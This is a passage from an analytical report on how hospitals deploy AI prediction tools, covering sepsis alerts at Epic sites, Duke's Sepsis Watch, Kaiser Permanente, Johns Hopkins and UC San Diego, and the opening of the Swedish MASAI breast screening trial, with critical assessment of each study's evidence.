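Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Version 2's scores also reflected staff's existing suspicions much less, since its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Version 2 was still generally less accurate than the published figures for hospitals' own models, such as Duke's Sepsis Watch.

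One hospital can't simply copy another's thresholds. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, partly because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth.

The last row of the table depends on hospital operations as well as on the model. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the laboratory hasn't yet reported a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. A hospital that drew blood sooner could improve on this without changing the model.

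The median warning before sepsis onset ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. Even these warnings may not leave enough time to act, because the onset time under Sepsis-3 may already be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the official onset.

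The definition of sepsis also changes the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. Across three standard definitions, the number of encounters with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under Sepsis-3 the AUC was 0.89, but it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. The model's scores may therefore still partly reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis.

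Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that muting could make the alerts less accurate. They studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, using version 2 without local training. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one when judged once per patient, but an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when judged hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience. When the researchers simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, which is close to chance. They think early false alerts often silenced later correct ones.

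### A before-and-after study

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) tried to measure whether patients did better, which Wong and colleagues had not done. It used data from 101,138 inpatient encounters at one health system. Staff could not see the model's output from June 2023 to 20 August 2024, but could from 21 August to 26 December 2024. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier period to predict what would have happened in the later one without alerts. These models predicted that 1.82% of patients would die, but 1.21% did. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than predicted.

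The reduction in deaths is probably too large for the alerts to explain. It equals a third of all expected deaths, and only about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. If this health system was typical, the alerts would have had to prevent almost every death among patients with sepsis.

Something else probably changed. The earlier period covered a full winter, while the later one ended in December. The later patients may also have been healthier in ways the record didn't capture, or the hospital may have changed its staffing or its other treatments. Models trained on the earlier period can adjust for recorded differences, but not for these unrecorded ones. Lower antibiotic use also suggests another change, because an alert meant to speed up antibiotics would not obviously reduce their use. A similar hospital that kept its alerts hidden over the same months would have made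 the comparison much more convincing.

### A better model or a better response

A fast response cannot help patients whom the model never flags. In Michigan, version 1 flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late or never given. Even if staff had acted on every alert immediately, they could have prevented late treatment for at most 7% of sepsis patients. A hospital like that has a strong case for a better model.

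MetroHealth's success with version 1 is the main evidence for a better response. Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that the Michigan study measured how well the model performs, whereas his trial tested whether physicians do better with it. The two hospitals' results are therefore compatible, because a model that ranks patients poorly can still be useful if it brings a pharmacist to the right patient often enough.

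But MetroHealth's pharmacists may also have received better alerts than Michigan's nurses would have. MetroHealth used the alerts only in the emergency department, where patients with sepsis may be easier to tell apart from the rest. When Wong and colleagues later applied one definition of sepsis at all four sites, version 2 of the model did best at MetroHealth and worst in Michigan.

The response probably accounts for a substantial part of MetroHealth's gain, mainly because the time from order to administration fell. But this is one finding from one emergency department, and it doesn't show that the pharmacist needed this model, or any model.

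When all four health systems switched to version 2, they kept the rest of their sepsis workflow the same. This is the "strong tool, same rules" comparison that the MetroHealth trial lacks. If they had also tracked time to antibiotics and deaths, and compared them with hospitals that stayed on version 1, they could have estimated how much a better model improves these outcomes when the response stays the same.

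## Sepsis Watch at Duke: a new job for rapid response nurses

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis model and designed the staff's response to it at the same time. The system, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Few hospitals have described such a project in as much detail, although most of the descriptions come from the team that built it.

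### Why Duke's earlier alerts failed

Duke had already tried pop-up warnings in the electronic health record. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pop-up could appear more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, that staff cancelled 86% of the warnings, and that patients did no better.

Duke's clinicians also believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, not from missed diagnoses. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, checks whether hospitals complete a set list of sepsis treatments, known as a bundle, within three and six hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department in the months before launch. Within three hours, 90%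 had a blood culture, 77% a lactate test and 62% antibiotics, but only 51% had all three.

These figures mostly support the clinicians. Staff took a blood culture from 90% of patients, so they usually suspected an infection, yet more than a third of patients did not get antibiotics in time. The 90% may be high partly because many definitions of sepsis require a culture order. When a physician already suspects sepsis, an earlier warning does little, and the patient could benefit more from someone who makes sure the antibiotics arrive.

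A model would also have little time to predict sepsis, because half of these patients met the criteria for it within two hours of arriving. A model that updated every hour would score them only once or twice before then.

### Who should get the alert

Duke gave the Sepsis Watch alerts to its rapid response nurses, who have critical care experience and help with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that emergency staff had learned to ignore alerts and that emergency physicians had no time to watch another app. The rapid response nurses' main job was already to look out for patients in trouble.

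The rapid response nurses worked in other parts of the hospital and had rarely dealt with emergency physicians, so in the four weeks before launch, Duke's team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships and lines of communication between the two groups.

The model is a neural network that Duke trained on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates each patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Its scores come without explanations. Clinical leaders accepted this in return for better accuracy, because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause. A separate set of fixed rules checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria.

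### The silent period and the alert limit

Sepsis Watch had a three-month silent period before launch. The team used this time to fix mismatches caused by changes in how the record stored data, and to test the whole system from the data link to the nurse's screen. They launched without the model component that estimated values between irregular measurements, because leaving it out saved engineering work and barely reduced accuracy.

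The first four users were clinicians who had helped design the system. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, probably so they could see what had happened to each patient. Duke told the leaders to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help, so the period was not completely silent. This was clearly the right policy, even if it could slightly affect the test's results.

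Duke based the alert threshold partly on how many high-risk alerts one nurse could handle, which the team agreed was up to four an hour. They chose a threshold of 60%, at which one in five alerts was correct. With two nurses on duty, Duke could have set a lower threshold and caught more cases with the same model.

Four patients an hour was a ceiling for busy periods. On an average day during the silent period, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 or so were at high risk, or less than one patient an hour in total. If each patient took the nurse 15 minutes, the average day would require just over five hours of work, but four patients in one hour would leave the nurse no time for anything else.

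### From the tablet to the treatment

On each 12-hour shift, one nurse carries a tablet with the Sepsis Watch app while doing their other duties, and hands it over when the shift ends. The app shows patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis as black cards and those at high risk as red cards. The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior emergency physician responsible for that patient.

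The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. If the physician decides the patient doesn't need sepsis treatment, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician decides to treat, the card moves to a treatment list and three-hour and six-hour timers start, as Duke Health explains to referring physicians. The nurse checks which items are still missing and follows up on them. The next team can see what remains to be done from a note in the patient's record.

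Only the red cards come from the neural network. Fixed rules produce the black ones, which probably prompted at least half of the calls, judging by the daily averages. A hospital could write such rules and assign a nurse to act on them without any AI. Much of what Duke built might therefore have worked with a far simpler tool, though Duke did not test this.

### What the governance committee did

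The governance committee included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, IT and Duke's innovation team. It met monthly during the six-month pilot, discussed individual cases of missed or failed treatment, and had to approve every change to the app or the workflow.

The committee and the front-line staff received a weekly report on how many new patients appeared in the app each day and at what hours, how long they waited before a nurse moved them to another list, and how many went on to treatment. The report also gave the share of treated patients who received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours.

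The waiting time was a good measure because the treatment timers start only when the physician decides to treat, so they don't count any delay in reaching the physician. The treatment figures, however, covered only patients on the treatment list. If 20 patients had sepsis, physicians agreed to treat 10, and all 10 received everything in time, the report would show 100%, even though half of the patients with sepsis had gone untreated.

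At first, after a physician ordered treatment, the rapid response nurse phoned the charge nurse, who managed intake for the emergency department and was supposed to pass the message on to the patient's bedside nurse. In an early change, the committee approved calling the bedside nurse directly. This removed a step between noticing that a patient had not received their antibiotics and telling the person who could give them.

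Duke was also unusually clear about who was accountable for the tool. The innovation team normally handed pilot projects to other departments after a year, but it kept responsibility for this one on the principle of "we built it, we own it". A large monitor in its office showed the model's current output. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, or down for about 29 hours in total. The clinical team set targets for improvement in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. A safety board that included senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw the project.

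### What the physicians and nurses thought

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses between January and April 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Four of the 15 had helped develop Sepsis Watch, which may have made the answers more favourable to it.

The nurses liked the app and thought it was accurate, but the physicians were less convinced. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Another said that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call an hour later, even when they had considered an infection and weren't very worried. The model uses clinicians' actions, such as tests and antibiotics, as inputs, so its alerts may partly reflect what physicians already suspect, as those from the first version of Epic's model did.

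Physicians also complained that the phone calls interrupted them. One called them "completely disruptive to workflow" and said they were even less helpful when they contained nothing new. Still, physicians said they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up. Some became more alert to sepsis because they expected a call.

Physicians could be hard to reach, and a nurse might wait an hour or two if the physician was resuscitating somebody. A rule naming a second physician to call would be an obvious remedy. Duke did start using a feature of the medical record that shows which physician is covering each patient.

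In the early weeks, some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits. They feared being sued for malpractice if a nurse warned them, they decided against treatment, and the patient then developed sepsis.

The nurses found it hard to press physicians who didn't know them. One said that urging a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", though that might be different if the nurses worked in the emergency department. Another never argued with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and the nurse had seen only a screen. Such deference is reasonable when four out of five high-risk alerts are wrong, but it made the call a weak check on a physician who was mistaken.

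After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when a physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. This should have removed many of the calls that annoyed physicians most. Duke's trial plan also included a process for nurses to order treatment themselves for suitable patients, which would have given them much more authority.

### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for two years. They argue that a new technology breaks existing working relationships and that somebody must do "repair work" before the technology can function. Data & Society, the research institute that published their report, says rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

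Sepsis Watch broke the usual chain of command. Nurses now had to phone senior physicians, often strangers, and suggest a diagnosis for patients the nurses had never seen. Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" after learning how the calls would work. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. Nurses learned to avoid calling during shift changes, to ask whether it was a good time to talk, and to mention a detail from the chart early to show that they had prepared.

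Reading the chart was the nurses' own idea. Sendak and colleagues say that the design team had not planned it, but it was standard procedure by the time Sandhu and colleagues described the workflow in 2020. It also made up for a much earlier decision to use a model whose predictions could not be explained. Physicians still wanted to know why a patient was on the list, so the nurses had to find reasons in the chart. In Wired's *AI Can Help Patients* (2020), Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, says of such questions, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

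Some staff invented their own explanations of the system. One nurse thought it searched for keywords, which it does not, and one physician told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. How Duke presented the system may have contributed to this. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that several physicians advised against using terms such as "machine learning" with other physicians. Duke's team called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. The team later changed its training and documentation in response to the nurses' feedback.

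Repair work can also slow the response. Nurses accepted some delay so that physicians would keep listening. They sometimes held back a call until the record contained more information, and they grouped several patients into one call to spare the physicians. Hao writes that they decided on a single call a day. If that was literally true, many warnings about the next four hours would have arrived too late. Sandhu and colleagues describe a milder practice, in which nurses grouped patients by area of the department.

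The nurses did get some recognition at Duke. Several told Sandhu and colleagues that they enjoyed the role, two helped design the system, and Sarro co-wrote one of the papers about it. Duke also created a full-time post to work with front-line staff and other departments. But the initial plan left out most of the persuading and preparing, so it set aside no time for that work. Royer (2020), summarising Elish and Watkins's report *Repairing Innovation*, argues that hospitals should pay properly for this kind of expertise.

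According to Royer, Elish and Watkins also question whether any improvement in care came from the app's alerts or simply from nurses regularly reminding physicians about sepsis. Duke introduced the model and the calls together, so their effects are hard to separate, as with MetroHealth's pharmacists.

### The cost in staff time

Duke estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four and a half years of work for one full-time employee. This excludes work by graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows. Sendak and colleagues say the project took much more effort than an earlier, simpler Duke model, which cost an estimated $220,000.

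Some of this spending paid for infrastructure that Duke now also uses for other models. In June 2019, Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals and adapted the workflows to each.

The nurses' time is additional and ongoing. At 15 minutes per patient and 21 patients a day, it would come to about 1,900 hours a year and exceed the original 8,000 hours in a little over four years. A hospital that budgets only for building or buying a model could easily overlook the nurses' time.

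Small hospitals would find the initial work harder to justify. At Duke, it took about one hour per flagged patient in the first year. A hospital with a quarter as many patients would spend about four hours per flagged patient on the same work. Sendak and colleagues also warn that hospitals without in-house technical and clinical expertise may face further costs.

Buying a finished model would avoid much of the development, but the hospital would still have to connect the model to its records, run a silent period, set a threshold and have a nurse available day and night. A small hospital may have one advantage, because its nurses and emergency physicians are more likely to know each other already.

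### A trial without published results

Duke registered a trial of Sepsis Watch, NCT03655626, before launch. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* dates the trial from November 2018 to July 2019, and MedPath's copy of the trial record lists 32,003 patients. The main outcome was the share of sepsis patients who received the full treatment bundle. Other outcomes included deaths, intensive care and length of stay. The record shows no results, and Duke does not appear to have published any elsewhere.

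The trial would have been limited anyway, because it compared patients before and after launch, with no control group. Duke considered randomising but decided against it, partly because the few specially trained nurses would probably have changed how they treated patients in both groups.

The claims that do exist are hard to interpret. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account from Duke's innovation institute, says the hospital's compliance with the three-hour bundle during the pilot was twice its average over the previous two years. But Sendak and colleagues counted 51% of patients as already getting the three main items in time just before launch, and twice that would be more than 100%. Medicare's measure is stricter or at least different, so DIHI's claim may still be correct. Some of the improvement could also have come before Sepsis Watch, especially as Duke was already under pressure to improve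 its Medicare scores.

Later papers have overstated the evidence. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says that Sepsis Watch improved compliance with the bundle, but it supports this with the figures from before launch.

### The same model at Summa Health

Elish told Hao that developing Sepsis Watch specifically for Duke's emergency department was key to its success, and doubted that a hospital could build a tool in one place and simply roll it out elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested part of this concern in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). They applied the model to 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

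The model's AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, about as good as the 0.94 Duke measured in its own emergency department in 2018. Another measure, roughly the average positive predictive value over all possible thresholds, ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. So the model ranked patients very well, but most of its alerts would be false at many of the thresholds a hospital might choose.

The study tested only the model. It did not examine whether Summa's nurses would phone physicians about the alerts, whether the physicians would answer, or whether patients would get antibiotics sooner. The model seems to work better outside Duke than Elish feared, but at Duke the other parts of the program took more persuasion than the model did.

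## Alert programmes with assigned responders: Kaiser Permanente, Johns Hopkins and UC San Diego

Duke never published whether its nurses' phone calls saved lives. Three other US health systems have reported death rates for alert programmes in which they expected particular staff to respond. All three reported fewer deaths, but they measured the difference in different ways, some more convincing than others.

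### Kaiser Permanente: nurses who screen from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that also insures its patients, runs the Advance Alert Monitor programme in its 21 Northern California hospitals. It covers any kind of deterioration, not only sepsis. Every hour, a logistic regression uses vital signs, laboratory results and past illnesses to estimate a ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% triggers an alert. At that threshold, the model identifies 49% of patients who deteriorate and raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The model's AUC is 0.82.

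Ward staff do not see these alerts directly. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes how a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital. The rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients, assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician can start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation to discuss which treatments the patient still wants, or do both. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital meets the programme's standards.

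This chain is workable because the model predicts 12 hours ahead. It would be too slow if the warning came only minutes before a crisis.

After a pilot in two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme in the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019, one or a few at a time. Escobar and colleagues studied hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. They compared 15,487 stays in which this happened after the hospital had introduced the programme with 28,462 in which it happened before. For the earlier group, they calculated the scores from old records.

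Staggering the start dates across hospitals helps to separate the programme's effect from general progress. Suppose deaths among high-risk patients fall from 20% to 16% at a hospital that has just started the programme, and from 20% to 19% over the same months at one that is still waiting. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of three percentage points.

Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Only 8% of ward patients reached the threshold, so this amounts to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients. The unadjusted death rate fell in all 19 hospitals.

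The analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which may exaggerate the fall in mortality at hospitals that joined just before the study ended. But a separate survival analysis that accounted for incomplete follow-up gave almost the same result.

Deaths did not fall significantly among patients who never reached the threshold. If Kaiser's hospitals had been improving care for everyone, these patients should have benefited too. In contrast, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that at another hospital group, deaths fell among patients with and without alerts after a deterioration model went live, so staff training or other changes may have been responsible. The comparison at Kaiser is still imperfect, because better general care for very sick patients would reduce deaths mainly among those who reached the threshold.

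Kaiser's evidence does not show what the programme changed at the bedside, which is its biggest gap. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients' care directives changed. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral and 9% less likely to enter intensive care. Conversations about patients' wishes could explain some of the drop in intensive care, since some patients decline it, but they would not obviously reduce deaths within 30 days. The researchers could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and close collaboration between staff as well as the software, which is plausible, but the study did not measure what each contributed.

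Small hospitals would struggle to run a similar remote-nurse programme on their own. In a hospital with 175 ward patients, the model would raise about five alerts a day, too few to justify having a nurse on duty around the clock just to handle them. Twenty-one such hospitals together would produce more than four alerts an hour.

### Johns Hopkins: comparing prompt with slow responses

Johns Hopkins assigns the response to the clinicians already treating the patient. Its sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), puts an icon in the health record without interrupting anyone's work. A physician or other senior clinician is asked to open a page and confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. Nurses can enter an assessment first.

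*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that, over two years at five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals. Few understood how the model worked, but this did not deter them. They cared more about being able to check an alert against the patient's condition. At their request, the hospital's version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which shortened the warning time somewhat but was meant to make the alerts more believable.

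Adams and colleagues published the patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

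The two groups probably differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose clinicians took longer to evaluate the alert may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without an alert. Clinicians at these hospitals were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day.

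"The rest" also includes patients whose alerts a clinician looked at promptly and dismissed. Clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when a patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to treat, and some would have died even if the clinician had confirmed the alert at once. There may also be some bias in the other direction, because the most obvious cases of sepsis are often the worst. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many of these differences, but health records don't show how busy or worried a physician was.

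All the patients in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison cannot show whether introducing TREWS reduced deaths. It shows only that flagged patients did better when someone quickly agreed with the alert. Johns Hopkins and some of the system's developers stand to earn money from TREWS through a licence to Bayesian Health, a company that one of the developers founded.

A Korean study has a more severe form of the same weakness. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 2,906 ward admissions with a high-risk alert and grouped them by whether staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those with a response (about 15 cases) and 2.07% of those without (about 31). But the rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00. Patients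 who deteriorated at night probably had both a slower response and worse care overall, and the analysis adjusted for the day of admission but not the hour of the alert. The group without a response might also include patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could act. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model.

### UC San Diego: comparing deaths with a forecast

At UC San Diego's two emergency departments, the alert goes to the patient's nurse. The model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates each hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from its training data, it makes no prediction, which reduces false alarms. When the nurse opens a high-risk patient's chart, a box lists the main reasons for the alert and offers three answers: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or will notify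 the physician immediately. The nurse can message the physician from the same box.

Gabriel Wardi, one of the researchers, told the reporter Dorothy Brooks that nurses have the most contact with patients and look after no more than four at once, while a physician may have more than a dozen. Physicians see only a small blue cross in the record. Before launch, the team ran the model silently for nine months and adjusted it after reviewing its mistakes.

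Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared septic patients in the 705 days before launch with those in the 145 days after it. They reported a 17% relative fall in deaths. This figure depends heavily on a forecast:

| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | |
| --- | --- |
| Before launch | 10.3% |
| Forecast for after launch, without COMPOSER | 11.4% |
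| Actual, after launch | 9.5% |

The 17% is the gap between the forecast death rate and the actual one. The actual rate was only about 8% lower than the rate before launch. Among the 1,152 patients treated after launch, that is about 9 fewer deaths, rather than the 22 given in the study.

Forecasting a rise made sense because the later period ran from December to April, and sepsis kills more people in winter. But the forecasting model had to learn this pattern from earlier winters, which fell during the pandemic. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for patients' COVID-19 infections and the number of emergency visits. If those winters were deadlier for some other reason, such as staff shortages, the forecast was too high.

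The changes in treatment also look too small to explain 22 fewer deaths. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time was 84.6%, against a forecast of 82.8%, a difference of roughly 21 patients. Timely antibiotics would have had to save nearly all of them. Some other patients may have been treated earlier within the time limit, and more received enough fluids, but a smaller effect on deaths seems more likely. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although both completed the sepsis treatment bundle more often.

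Boussina and colleagues suggest that the nurses' messages explain the benefit. After adjustment, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify the physician than when the nurse gave no answer. But the difference was almost as large, about 19 hours, when the nurse answered that treatment was already in progress, and the message cannot have caused treatment that had already begun. More likely, nurses gave both answers for obviously septic patients, who would have received antibiotics early anyway.

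### What happens when nobody acts

| | Kaiser Permanente | Johns Hopkins | UC San Diego |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to see the alert | A nurse working remotely | The treating clinicians | The patient's emergency nurse |
| What that person should do | Read the chart and contact the rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician | Confirm, dismiss or pause the alert | Choose one of three answers, and contact the physician if worried |
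| If they do nothing | The work is a dedicated job, and the same nurse checks that the hospital follows through | The clinician can carry on working, and project teams review each unit's use weekly | The nurse can close the chart without answering |

Of the three programmes, only Kaiser's has someone outside the ward check whether the ward has acted, much as Duke's rapid response nurses do with their lists of missing treatments. In San Diego, a nurse who answers "will notify" silences the alert for 12 hours, whether or not the physician replies. This relies on nurses taking the alert seriously, and they seem to have done so, leaving only 5.9% of alerts unanswered and promising to notify the physician in more than half of cases. It probably helped that each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month.

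### How well the designs isolate the programme

Of the three studies, Kaiser's is the best at separating the programme's effect from general improvement. It compares hospitals with and without the programme over the same period, whereas the San Diego study had no comparison hospital. Kaiser's study also counts every patient who reached the threshold, whether or not anybody responded, so slow responses count against the programme. The Johns Hopkins study instead uses patients with slow responses as its comparison group. The main weakness of Kaiser's study is that only the first three hospitals started in a random order. The order of the others depended on geography and on when the teams that set up the programme were available.

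Randomised trials provide stronger evidence, but their results are mixed. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial in 74 hospital units of a warning system based on nurses' notes and measurements. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier and much smaller trial by Kollef and colleagues, which sent alerts to a rapid response team, where Kaiser's alerts also end up. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists another trial, run at several sites, in which a digital warning score did not reduce deaths.

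The randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is mostly about how quickly patients are treated. Besides the MetroHealth trial, the 2026 review covers one at a Thai hospital, where an AI alert raised the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alerts were associated with 19% fewer deaths. Pooling studies does not remove biases they share, such as those from launching an alert together with new training.

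A programme like Kaiser's probably saves lives, though perhaps fewer than its study estimates. None of the three studies separates the effect of the model from that of the response. Kaiser and San Diego introduced both together, as Duke did. Johns Hopkins kept the model the same while the speed of response varied, but that speed depended partly on workload and the patients' symptoms.

In Kaiser's two pilot hospitals, ward clinicians saw the scores on a dashboard every six hours. Kaiser later hid the scores from ward clinicians and added remote nurses, and so by accident came close to a useful comparison of the two arrangements. But two hospitals are too few to compare with 19, and Kaiser also began updating the scores more often.

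### Trials that change the response

Recent follow-up studies have mostly changed the model or again tested the alert and the response to it together. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how researchers in San Diego added a language model that considers other diagnoses, such as heart failure, when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. In Korea, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a trial at several hospitals that will introduce the cardiac arrest alert in a random order. This should remove most of the selection bias in the earlier Korean study, but it still won't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the response.

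A hospital that already uses an alert can estimate the effect of the response without a trial by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are about equally ill, but staff respond only to those who score 61. A sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is probably due to the response. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applies this method to Epic's deterioration score in four general medicine units at one hospital. The method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and those with much higher scores may benefit more or less.

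One 2026 trial did randomise the response separately, though for patients who had already gone home. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* describes four groups, each with a low- or high-intensity questionnaire and a standard or enhanced team to deal with worrying answers. The enhanced teams also contacted patients on their own initiative in the first week. Nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts, but of the 887 patients, only 60% enrolled in the monitoring. Among members of the hospital group's health plan, the enhanced team made little difference to how many saw a primary care doctor within a week: 42% against 46% with the low-intensity questionnaire, and 47% against 46% with the high-intensity one.

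These alerts came from patients' answers rather than an AI model, but a hospital could randomise the response to its ward alerts in the same way.

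## Reading medical images: breast screening in Sweden and eye screening in Thailand

Unlike alerts, which give staff extra work, an AI tool that reads medical images can reduce their work, but only if somebody decides which images fewer people will look at. For a breast screening trial in Sweden, this decision was written into the reading rules before the trial began. In Thailand, Google tested an eye screening tool in clinics that weren't ready for it, and had to change a referral rule during the test.

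### Who reads a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they see signs of cancer. In the region of southern Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

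Double reading is a lot of work for a modest gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a different rule. A commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores. If a mammogram scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the images first without the marks.

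Radiologists kept the final decision on every recall. They were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they clearly did not base recalls on the score alone.

In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone. If the AI failed to give a score, which happened for 0.7% of women, the mammogram went back to standard double reading without the woman having to do anything. After 80,000 women had taken part, the researchers checked that the AI group's detection rate had not dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000, a rate low enough for them to stop the trial.

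### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two reading methods after their images were taken. The screening results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

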